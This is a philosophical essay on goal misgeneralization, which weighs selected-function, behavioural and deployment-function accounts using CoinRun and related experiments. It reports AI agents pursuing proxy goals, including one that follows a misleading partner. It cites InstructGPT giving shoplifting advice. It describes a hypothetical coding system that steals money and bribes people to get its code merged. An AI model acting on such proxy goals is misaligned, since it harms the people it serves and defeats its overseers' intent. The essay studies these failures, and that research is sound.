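A white moth can do nothing about a dark tree, but a better-trained policy could reach the misplaced coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a few of the training levels, the resulting agents did much better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training methods in games where the goal is a piece of cheese. In two of these games, every method produced policies that did well in ordinary levels, whatever mix of levels they had trained on. In levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, some policies still did well, while those that did badly mostly failed because they pursued the proxy. If one policy succeeds in a level where another fails, the difference must lie in the policies, which suggests that the failing one is defective.

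Trinh and Nguyen's result makes the suggestion more specific. An agent that doesn't represent the coin seems rather like an animal that can't see its food, and blindness is a defect.

The mismatch theorist can reply that blindness is a defect in a hoverfly because sight helped its ancestors catch females, but there is no reason to think the CoinRun agent ever got coins by tracking where they were. The agent lacks this ability only by comparison with a policy that different training might have produced, and has not lost an ability that training preserved. We should judge a feature by what selection actually kept. If we judged it by what selection might have kept, every organism would be defective, since we can always imagine a better one.

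Millikan imagines a case that supports this reply. In it, engineering constraints prevent all normal hoverflies from responding to images that cross the retina at certain speeds. Responding to females at those speeds is still their function, and they fail to perform it, but a fly with this blind spot is a normal member of its species.

The blind spot isn't a mismatch either, because the environment hasn't changed and selection never removed the limitation. An AI system could fail in the same way if a few of its training levels had misplaced coins and it missed those coins during training too. Its later failures would then not be due to a new environment, even if the change in environment made them more common. But the original CoinRun agent had no such levels in training, so "mismatch" remains the better description of its failure.

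The defect theorist can make a better argument from the agent's development. Thalidomide damages arms by changing the environment they grow in, so a single case can involve both a mismatch and a defect. Perhaps training levels with the coin always in one place did something similar to the agent. This claim is easier to defend if the policy derives its function from PPO, the algorithm that produced it. Millikan notes that a producing device sometimes works in abnormal conditions, so that its products can't perform the functions they derive from it. If researchers kept using PPO because its policies scored well in levels like the training ones, PPO did its job here and the policy is sound. If they kept using it because its policies also worked in unfamiliar levels, the policy may be malformed. Judged by the agent's own training history, however, the failure is still a mismatch.

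In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues doubt that selected functions can support verdicts of "intact" or "broken" at all. Philosophers base such verdicts on these functions because the functions are supposed to explain why traits exist. Christie and colleagues argue that they explain this only under restrictive assumptions, which often fail when the environment varies or when selection itself changes which traits do well. CoinRun training involves some feedback of this sort, since an agent that improves gets further through the levels and meets situations that earlier versions never reached. But the coin's position relative to the end of the level, the condition that matters most here, never varied. The doubt is more serious for systems trained on a wide mixture of tasks.

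### Where the fault lies

If the agent is malfunctioning, the fault is in the model, and the natural response is to look for damage and repair or replace the model. If the failure is a mismatch, looking for damage is probably a waste of time, because the fault is in how training and deployment fit together, and people can change either one.

Jackdaws and moths illustrate the difference. A jackdaw that grows up with a human will court humans when it matures, because it learned early in life what a mate looks like. Surrounding it with other jackdaws later would not help, so the remedy is to raise the next one differently. For the moths, paler trees would be enough, without any change in how they developed. Either kind of remedy would work for the CoinRun agent. Developers could vary the coin's position in training or use the agent only in levels where the coin is at the end.

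Another remedy in deployment is to let the agent ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen let their agents turn to a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. This makes sense if the agent is intact and does not represent the coin, because moving the coin would then barely disturb its internal state. Developers who monitor a model only for signs of internal trouble could miss this kind of failure until it has done some harm.

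Calling the failure a mismatch does not settle who is to blame. No one chose the environment in which moths evolved, but developers choose the training levels and often the deployment. If they knew the coins would move, they should have trained the agent on levels where the coins were not at the end. If they warned users that the agent worked only with coins at the end and a user ignored the warning, the fault lies in how the agent was deployed. People who define malfunction by the developer's intentions could still call the agent's behaviour a malfunction in both cases, even though its weights have not changed since training.

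## The view that a goal is whatever current behaviour pursues

A malfunction and a mismatch are both failures to perform a function, so neither diagnosis fits the CoinRun agent unless it still has the function of getting coins. Machine-learning researchers usually don't assume that it does. They infer the agent's goal from its current behaviour and treat its training only as the cause of that goal. Similarly, growing up in Lyon might explain why someone speaks French, but we can tell that they speak it without knowing where they grew up.

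The view draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes it as, roughly, the claim that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Both main definitions of goal misgeneralization use the intentional stance.

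### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward, R, the intended objective. R assigns a number to every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward under R in a changed environment because it still acts capably, but as though it were maximizing some other reward, R′, which they call the behavioural objective. For the CoinRun agent, R rewards touching the coin and R′ might reward moving right.

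Almost anything acts as though it were maximizing something, so Langosco and colleagues narrow the definition with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares describing a system as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with describing it as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is best described as a device, because physics predicts its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, the rule would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of what the network does.

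In a grid world, the test works like this:

1. List the goals the system might have. Langosco and colleagues used one for each accessible square, with a reward of 1 for being on that square and 0 elsewhere.
2. For each goal, work out the best moves from every square. Suppose that the system makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes some other move. Calculate how probable the observed path τ would then be, and average the result over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
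3. Average over all the goals. The result, p_agt(τ), measures how well goal-seeking predicts the path.
4. Do the same for devices, each of which chooses its move according to what is in the cell directly ahead. This gives p_dev(τ).
5. Compare the two. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

In symbols, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where the sum runs over the possible rewards and η(R) is the weight of each one before anyone sees the path. The formula for p_dev is the same, with devices in place of rewards.

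Suppose a path consists of 20 moves, each of which is the only best move towards a certain square. A system choosing among four directions at random would take that path about once in a trillion attempts. A system seeking that square would take it once in 21 attempts, after averaging over ε. Even if we divide that probability by about 400, the number of squares the system might have been seeking, the path is still far more probable under goal-seeking than under random choice. It is usually less probable under a device than under goal-seeking, because the route to a particular square requires different moves in places that look the same from one cell away.

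Under the formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the paths it takes. The same calculation shows which goals best explain those paths. It does not use the agent's training history, although the definition uses R, the reward from training, to determine whether the reward is low.

When Langosco and colleagues tried the test, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for paths that imitated a memorized route and wandered randomly elsewhere. The researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than recording them from trained networks, so the result shows only that the test handles clear cases. They acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in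 complex environments.

Orseau and colleagues did not apply the test to CoinRun, and the agent might not pass. One of the paths they examined came from a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts that path much better than a goal of avoiding walls does, so the test classifies the system as a device. Perhaps a similar rule, such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way", would predict the CoinRun agent's path as well as any goal does. If so, the standard example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition.

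### Capabilities and consistent goals

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a looser definition that needs no probabilities. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things are true in the new setting:

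1. The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues do not require the first condition. If the coin is on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, and the agent runs on to the end of the level, it earns no reward. Its path may still look goal-directed, so this case could satisfy their definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent couldn't have got the coin whatever its goal was.

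The ordinary CoinRun agent probably meets the condition for being capable on Shah and colleagues' provisional definition. It can already run and jump, so it should learn to reach coins much sooner than an untrained agent. It would not count as capable if that meant being able to seek out the coin now. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, the agent earned almost the same reward after they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it got misplaced coins only by running into them. The condition goes a little beyond current behaviour, since it concerns what the agent would do after further training.

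### An agent that follows a misleading partner

Researchers designed most of the known examples of goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues found one in an agent that another team had already built. The agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes randomly each episode. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it observes the reward it has just received.

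In training, the world sometimes contained a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the correct order but might disappear partway through. Nothing in the reward encouraged the agent to follow the partner, though the agent also had to learn to predict where the partner was. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and carry on alone once the partner had gone. With this strategy it typically got the order right on its first try.

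Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, and stopped partners from disappearing. They ran the agent 100 times with each kind of partner. Although the agent could have responded to the negative rewards by abandoning its partner and exploring, it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to another. It collected more and more negative reward and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

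The agent could still navigate competently. By contrast, when its view of the world was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually gets a reward of about 0 or 1, so in this case the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

In training, the agent's behaviour was consistent with both the goal of visiting the spheres in order and the goal of following the partner. Beside the anti-expert, its behaviour is consistent only with following the partner, so on the behavioural view that is now its goal. A defender of the gap account would say that the habit of following persisted because it led to the right spheres, and that leading to them is still its function. This is plausible, but the agent also had to learn to predict the partner's position, so some of the features that track the partner may have persisted for that reason instead.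 People who only want to know what the agent is pursuing don't need to know why the habit or the features persisted.

### Goals without histories

Someone who identifies goals by current behaviour needs only the system and some situations to put it in, which is a considerable advantage. They do not have to show that gradient descent is a kind of selection, find a population inside a neural network, or work out which conditions were Normal.

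Because this view identifies a goal from current behaviour, it applies even to systems whose histories do not easily fit a theory of selected functions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the value of each letter before evaluating an expression such as *q + f*. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?", as if it had to ask at least one question. The examples were part of the prompt and did not change Gopher's weights, so it is hard to see how they could have selected anything in the network.

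Shah and colleagues also describe a toy assistant with no neural network. It learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by searching for weights on cost, stops and night flying that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which fit those choices equally well, and then books her an expensive night flight.

This view also solves the puzzle of Butlin's imitator, the network trained to copy the CoinRun agent's every move. The two networks behave alike, so they have the same goal. An exact copy that came into existence by accident would have that goal too.

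The main reason to define a goal by current behaviour is that current behaviour is what people have to guard against. Shah and colleagues imagine a very capable programming system that learned to write useful code but whose goal is to have people click "merge", which accepts its code into a project. It eventually steals money and bribes people to click. People would need protection from this behaviour even though training had preserved the system's features because they led to useful code.

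### Many goals for one pattern of behaviour

This view is hard to apply because the same behaviour fits many goals. Langosco and colleagues admit that the CoinRun agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than simply moving right. Further tests can separate these two goals, but other goals will still fit the behaviour. For example, the flight assistant books the same flight whether its weight on cost is 1 or 0.999.

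Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that more testing cannot remove the problem. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We could add such details to the description of its goal indefinitely. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

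We can at least guess at an animal's likely goals, such as food and safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two predict the same behaviour. There may be no fact about which combination the model has.

Sometimes the best-fitting goal is little more than a summary of what the agent did, and doesn't sound much like a goal. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting the now useless shields at the expense of apples, though it did not ignore the apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere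 between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

A follower of Dennett can accept most of this. If attributing a goal is just a way of predicting behaviour, then two goals that predict the same behaviour are equally good attributions, and we aren't missing any fact if we can't choose between them. But then "the agent's goal" no longer refers to one definite thing, and whether the goal has changed depends partly on how we describe it.

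### Faults in behavioural tests

Even for a specific goal, behaviour can be a poor guide to whether a system has it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its choices. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than another for finding cheese, so a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They consider this a technical fault that researchers could easily fix, and Shah and colleagues' first condition would already exclude the case because the mouse cannot get any cheese. The problem is harder when there is cheese and a second mouse competing for it. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing its rival, or it may have a bad sense of smell.

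A system can also fail at its goal because it is wrong about the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of various sizes to reach a goal square. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions were around 70% accurate and usually put the goal close to where it was. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one. An observer who looked only at the real grid would have counted these moves as evidence that the model didn't have the goal.

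Some of the matches may be coincidences, since more than one of the four possible moves is often correct. Arghal and colleagues also found that altering the model's activity at a single layer did not change its moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe recovered. Still, the experiment shows how a system could pursue the intended goal and still fail in a way that looks like indifference to it.

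In another version, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. We could say that it had a second, weaker goal of getting keys, or that the key distracted it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, the most informative description of this behaviour refers to the model's history.

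Even if we know a system's goal, its behaviour in training may not be enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how patients do on each. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit everything the AI has observed. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. We cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, so we cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

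Bellot and colleagues show that the AI's past behaviour supports no conclusion about its choices off distribution if it may also have learned a proxy goal and we assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the AI already has a disposition to choose one treatment or the other, and that its goal depends on this whole disposition, not just the part we have seen. This is reasonable, but it means we may discover the goal only when the AI starts to pursue it in a situation where it shouldn't.

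### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent raises a further problem, because two of its parts, the actor and the critic, learned different proxies. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and PPO, the algorithm that trained the agent, uses these estimates to determine whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

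Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times it reached the wall, it kept going through to the other side.

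The actor was moving right, while the critic assigned a high value to the wall, so it is not quite right to say that the agent was trying to reach the wall. This raises the question of whether the agent has one goal or two.

On a strict version of the behavioural view, an agent with an actor and a critic has one goal. Only the actor chooses moves, so the agent's goal is to move right. The critic is used for training, and researchers could remove it afterwards without changing what the agent does. On this view the critic has no goal, because all it does is estimate value. Langosco and colleagues do attribute a proxy objective to it, but they can do so only by looking at its estimates, which never show up in the agent's path. Anyone who counts those estimates as evidence about what the agent wants no longer infers goals from behaviour alone, and will get two incompatible answers about the agent's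 goal.

The gap account can assign the critic the function of predicting reward and the actor the function of earning it. Both perform these functions badly off distribution, but the agent as a whole can still have a single goal, to get coins. This description is neater, although it depends on the claim that training selected for coins.

### The standard behind "mis-"

The word "misgeneralization" suggests that the agent has gone wrong. A defender of etiological functions can object that the behavioural view cannot explain how. The CoinRun agent pursues the far end of the level and gets there, so it is doing well by the standard of what it currently pursues. To call this a failure, we need a standard that the agent falls short of, which a selected function can supply but a description of what the agent does cannot.

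The usual reply is that the designers' reward supplies the standard. Both definitions already include it. Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new environment, and Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the function that scored the model in training. It is normal to judge something by an outside standard. When someone dials a wrong number, the phone works perfectly, and the number is wrong only because the caller wanted to speak to someone else.

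This works well for CoinRun, where the game still rewards touching the coin wherever it is. Other rewards do not extend so clearly to new situations. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its answers, to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when this is harmful, because its training included few harmful questions. But the people judging its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their judgements of such answers were inconsistent. If the reward has no definite value for an answer, we cannot use it to decide whether the answer is a failure. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this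 is goal misgeneralization.

One can also ask why the coin reward should be the standard. The CoinRun agent would score badly on countless other rewards, such as one for bumping into as many enemies as possible, and nobody counts those low scores as failures. One answer is that training used the coin reward. In that case the agent's history determines what counts as a failure, as well as causing its behaviour, and a defender of the behavioural view who gives this answer has accepted a good part of the gap account. The other answer is that the designers wanted the agent to get coins, in which case the standard comes from their intentions.

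Langosco and colleagues blur this difference by calling the training reward the "intended objective". Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers have in mind, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. They treat goal misgeneralization as a discrepancy between the last two.

A defender of the behavioural view can accept all of this by reading an agent's goal off its behaviour and taking the standard of failure from somewhere else. But they have to give up the idea that the agent fails by a standard of its own. The flight assistant fails only Alice when it books an expensive seat on a night flight, because that booking is exactly what its weights favour.

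## The view that designers and users give a model its function

Alice uses the flight assistant to book flights she would like, and her purpose gives us a standard for when it fails, which we couldn't get from its weights. People ordinarily judge tools by what they are used for. A bread knife that won't cut bread is a bad bread knife, however it was made.

AI systems seem to be artefacts, things that people make for a purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reviews several accounts of where an artefact's function comes from. Some philosophers appeal to the designers' intentions and others to the users' practices and goals. There are also etiological accounts and causal-role accounts, and on the latter a spam filter's function is the part it plays in an email system. According to Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, Bence Nanay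 holds that an artefact has the function of producing an effect if producing it would contribute to its users' goals.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 conference, applies this kind of view to AI. The abstract is unsigned, but the author is probably Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen. Umeå University announced a talk in which Williams tentatively makes the same argument, that we should judge an AI model's success by the context in which people deploy it and not by its training history. The talk also covers the subject of an earlier paper by Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

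The conference paper is about representation. A pattern of activity in a language model might represent grapefruit, or it might represent only the word "grapefruit". Many philosophers settle such questions by asking what information the pattern has the function of carrying. On this approach, if a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, it represents flies in frogs today. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) extends the approach to language models, arguing that fine-tuning on people's preferences can give the models' internal states functions that involve the world. The conference paper agrees that representation depends on function but denies that the functions of AI systems come from training.

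Instead, it proposes deployment functions, which it defines first for whole systems and then for their components:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. If a group of neurons helps the chatbot answer correctly by keeping track of which country a question is about, then keeping track of the country is the function of those neurons.

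The second definition resembles Cummins's causal-role functions, but Cummins lets us start from any capacity we want to explain, whereas a deployment function starts from something the system is supposed to do. The paper concludes that a component that stops making its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not merely playing a different causal role.

This conclusion is hard to get from the definition as it stands. A component that has stopped doing F no longer contributes anything by doing F, so it seems to have lost the function. The word "characteristic" is meant to prevent this, but then we need to know what makes a contribution characteristic. Suppose part of the CoinRun network responds to the wall at the end of the level and used to guide the agent to coins. To say that this part is now failing, we have to look back at the levels in which it succeeded. A defender of deployment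 functions can do that, but only by bringing back some history, though of use rather than training.

### Hurshman's argument and Roman concrete

Nobody designs the individual parts of a neural network. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks therefore have no functions derived from intentions. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* presents the argument, engineers could give a component such a function only if they had certain beliefs about how the network works at that level, which they lack. This describes engineers' knowledge fairly, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) likewise observes that the parts of deep networks develop specialized roles that designers often did not anticipate.

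The argument does not apply to the functions of whole systems. The CoinRun designers knew they wanted the agent to get coins, but they could not have had in mind the function of any particular group of weights.

The conference paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. The paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. In the same way, the engineers' intentions for a whole network can give its components functions, even though the engineers have no idea what the components do.

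The example is a good answer to Hurshman if we agree that the minerals have a function and not just a useful effect. It is much weaker evidence that the function comes from intentions. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because earlier sea walls made with it had lasted, then the minerals were in later walls partly because of what they had done in earlier ones. Millikan's definition would then give them the same function without mentioning anyone's intentions. To separate the two explanations, we would have to look at the first batch of concrete ever made. Its minerals would have a deployment function as soon as someone built a sea wall with it, but no history of success to give them a selected function. It is not obvious what to say about this case, and few people are likely to have strong intuitions about it.

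### What interpretability researchers want to explain

The conference paper accepts that selected functions also allow for malfunction and for misrepresentation, in which a component fails to carry the information it should. Its case for preferring deployment functions therefore rests on their relevance to interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers in this field want to predict and reduce failures and build models that serve people better. According to the paper, they therefore need to know how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for now. Those contributions may differ from the roles that training stabilized.

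This view is plausible as a claim about what counts as success, but explaining a model's failures may require looking at its training. If a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, the staff want to know when it misreads them and have no reason to care whether it still does well at some task from its training. But they may also want to know why it misreads them, and the answer may lie in that training. Picking up useless keys was a mistake for Arghal and colleagues' language model because it didn't serve their purpose, but they suggested that the model's training explained the mistake.

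### Whose intentions count

On this view, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system acts competently off distribution but its disposition does not serve its deployment function. The CoinRun agent misgeneralizes because people want it to get coins and it runs past them. Unlike the behavioural view, this view lets us say that the agent fails at what it is for. The view also covers systems without a suitable training history. For example, Gopher's needless question about 6 was a failure because the researchers were using the model to evaluate expressions.

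However, people's intentions often conflict. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that the objectives of training, deployment, institutions and users may all differ. InstructGPT's designers wanted it to be harmless, but someone who asks it how to shoplift is using it to get that advice. Under the definition, use is enough to create a function, so giving the advice would be one of InstructGPT's functions. Refusing would then be a failure to perform that function, while giving the advice would be a failure by the designers' intentions.

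We therefore need a rule about whose intentions count in determining a deployment function. One option comes from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas's work on what makes two artefacts the same kind of thing. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, they consider both what an artefact is designed to do and the social and normative setting in which people design and deploy it, including a normal configuration that design practice and standards typically shape. If we treated deployment functions similarly, OpenAI's published purposes and the ordinary uses of chatbots would count for more than the wishes of one shoplifter. The drawback is that a system's function would no longer depend simply on what someone is using it to do.

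### Three versions of CoinRun

We can compare this view with the gap account by imagining three versions of CoinRun in which the agent behaves identically, running past a misplaced coin to the end of the level.

The first case is the original experiment. In the second, a programming error rewards the agent for touching the wall at the end of the level, and nobody notices because the coin is always beside the wall. In the third, a game company that doesn't care about coins uses the original agent to check whether new levels can be crossed from start to finish.

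| Version | Gap account | Deployment-function account |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is for coins, and the designers want coins | The function is to get coins, and the agent fails | The function is to get coins, and the agent fails |
| The reward is for the wall, but the designers want coins | The function is to touch the wall, and the agent succeeds | The function is to get coins, and the agent fails |
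| The reward was for coins, but the company wants level testing | The function is to get coins, and the agent fails | The function is to cross levels, and the agent succeeds |

The table takes the selected function from the agent's own training history, not from the purpose of the whole training set-up.

In the second version, the gap account fits the usual terminology better. AI researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward, and this agent has learned exactly what the faulty reward reinforced. The agent's behaviour and the designers' wishes are the same in both versions, so a defender of deployment functions has to mention the reward as well to draw the distinction. But the people who rely on a system may care very little about it. Someone who acts on a convincing but wrong answer is unlikely to be reassured that the system performed its selected function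 by winning approval.

The third version seems to favour deployment functions. According to the gap account, the agent fails whenever it runs past a coin, even though it is doing everything the company wants. A gap between function and disposition is therefore not always a problem for anyone. But the deployment account's verdict is not entirely clear either, because its definition counts design as well as use, so the agent arguably still has the function of getting coins alongside its new one. The table follows the conference paper's emphasis on present use.

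Suppose the company instead uses the agent to hunt enemies, and the agent expertly dodges them, as it did in training. The agent is acting competently, but its designers never considered this use, and its disposition does not serve its deployment function. On a simple version of the account, this is goal misgeneralization, but it would be more natural to say that the company chose the wrong tool. We could exclude the case by requiring that the system served its deployment function on the training distribution. That requirement seems sensible, but it makes training part of the definition again.

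### Replies from the etiologist

Defenders of etiological functions can object that people's intentions do not explain why these particular weights exist. Capraru holds that to give a thing's function is to help explain the thing itself. Capraru's theory covers organs and artefacts with a single condition, which has two parts:

- The thing's origin has a causal explanation.
- That explanation places the thing under a norm to produce a certain effect, and thereby to contribute to the "homestates" of whatever produced it.

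A homestate is a state that something tends to reach by adjusting to disturbances, the way a pigeon released far from home finds its way back. A norm here is a standard that a thing can depart from, so a heart can be subject to a norm to pump blood even though nobody has ordered it to.

Capraru does not discuss AI, but the theory suggests a difference between designers and later users. The CoinRun researchers' aims can help explain why the agent exists, because they produced it. The game company played no part in the agent's origin, so the company's wishes cannot give the agent a function, however well the agent serves them.

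The researchers' intentions explain why someone trained a network to get coins, but many different sets of weights could have satisfied those intentions. To explain why training arrived at these weights, we have to describe the training itself. *Artefacts as Realizers* makes the related complaint that attempts to make intention-based theories account for the material side of artefacts have failed.

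A defender of deployment functions can answer that functions don't have to explain why a thing exists. Cummins thought so too, and interpretability researchers may be content with an explanation of what a component contributes. The defender can also point out that developers sometimes train several models and release the one that best suits their purpose. The developers' intentions then help explain why people use these weights and not others. An etiologist can accept this, since choosing a model for what it does is a further round of selection.

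A function can also depend on both intentions and history. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has a proper function in Millikan's sense, to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries, because its designers intended this and succeeded. A thermostat's display can likewise state the temperature truly, although the thermostat has no intentions of its own. An accidental duplicate of the model, with no designers and no training on human-written text, would not be stating truths. It would, however, acquire a deployment function as soon as someone used it to answer questions. That helps if we want to know whether the duplicate is working, but it is a drawback if we think a thing's function should explain how it came to be as it is.

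Etiologists could also object that, on this view, a change of user would change a model's function without changing the model or its past. Suppose the researchers sell the CoinRun agent to the game company. Running past a coin would count as a failure before the sale and a success after it, yet it seems strange that a sale could correct a failure of learning. Similarly, if two customers run copies of the same weights at the same time, one copy may be misgeneralizing while the other works perfectly.

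A model that starts to fail when its users change, without changing itself, is less strange if the failure is a relation between the model and its use. A parked car can likewise become illegally parked when the council changes the rules. Etiologists should be careful about objecting to this, because selected functions also depend on something outside the model's present state. Two networks with identical weights can have different selected functions if one of them came about by accident. Etiologists can still say that a model's past, unlike its users, does not change from day to day.

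Etiological theories also allow functions to change, but only through new history. Capraru notes that penguins' flippers have the function of aiding diving, not flight, although some of their remote precursors did have the function of aiding flight. The CoinRun agent could similarly acquire a new function if companies kept copying it because it was good at testing levels. Later copies would exist partly because earlier ones had tested levels well, so both accounts could then assign them that function. On the deployment account, the first copy would have had it from its first day of use.

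## Whether training selected the intended goal or its proxy

The gap account assumes that training gave the CoinRun agent the function of getting coins. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so someone could argue that training gave the agent the function of reaching the end instead. The agent would then be performing its function when it ran past a misplaced coin, and the only problem would be that the designers had wanted something else. Because the agent's function and disposition would match, the gap account would not cover the standard example of goal misgeneralization.

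### Flies and small dark things

Frogs raise the same problem. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and the habit persisted because it fed the frog's ancestors. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. A frog that snaps at flies would then eat the same meals as a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, the snap is a mistake if snapping is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small dark moving things.

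Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that natural selection cannot settle which of these the snapping is for. To settle it, we would need to know what would have happened if most of the small dark things had been pellets. Fodor thinks only two things could make such a claim true: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or a law about which traits win. His example of the first is a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices may also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects for price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor doubts that there are laws about which traits win, because so much depends on circumstances. Being green on a green background hides an animal from predators, for example, but may also hide it from mates.

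In reply, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, relies on a distinction from his earlier work. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles, but selection for roundness, since a round green marble would also get through.

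Fodor accepts this verdict about the toy and says that the structure of the mechanism makes it true. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not make such verdicts true as well. If a mechanism responds to one property and not to another, that is enough to make the first property the cause, without a mind or a general law.

### What the reward responds to

We know exactly how CoinRun's reward works, so CoinRun is more like the marble toy than like a frog's pond. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes how to separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. To find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy, one can serve each without the other. To find out whether hearts evolved because they pump or because they thump, one could in principle stop a heart from pumping while it still thumps, then muffle the thump while it still pumps,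 and see which change harms the animal.

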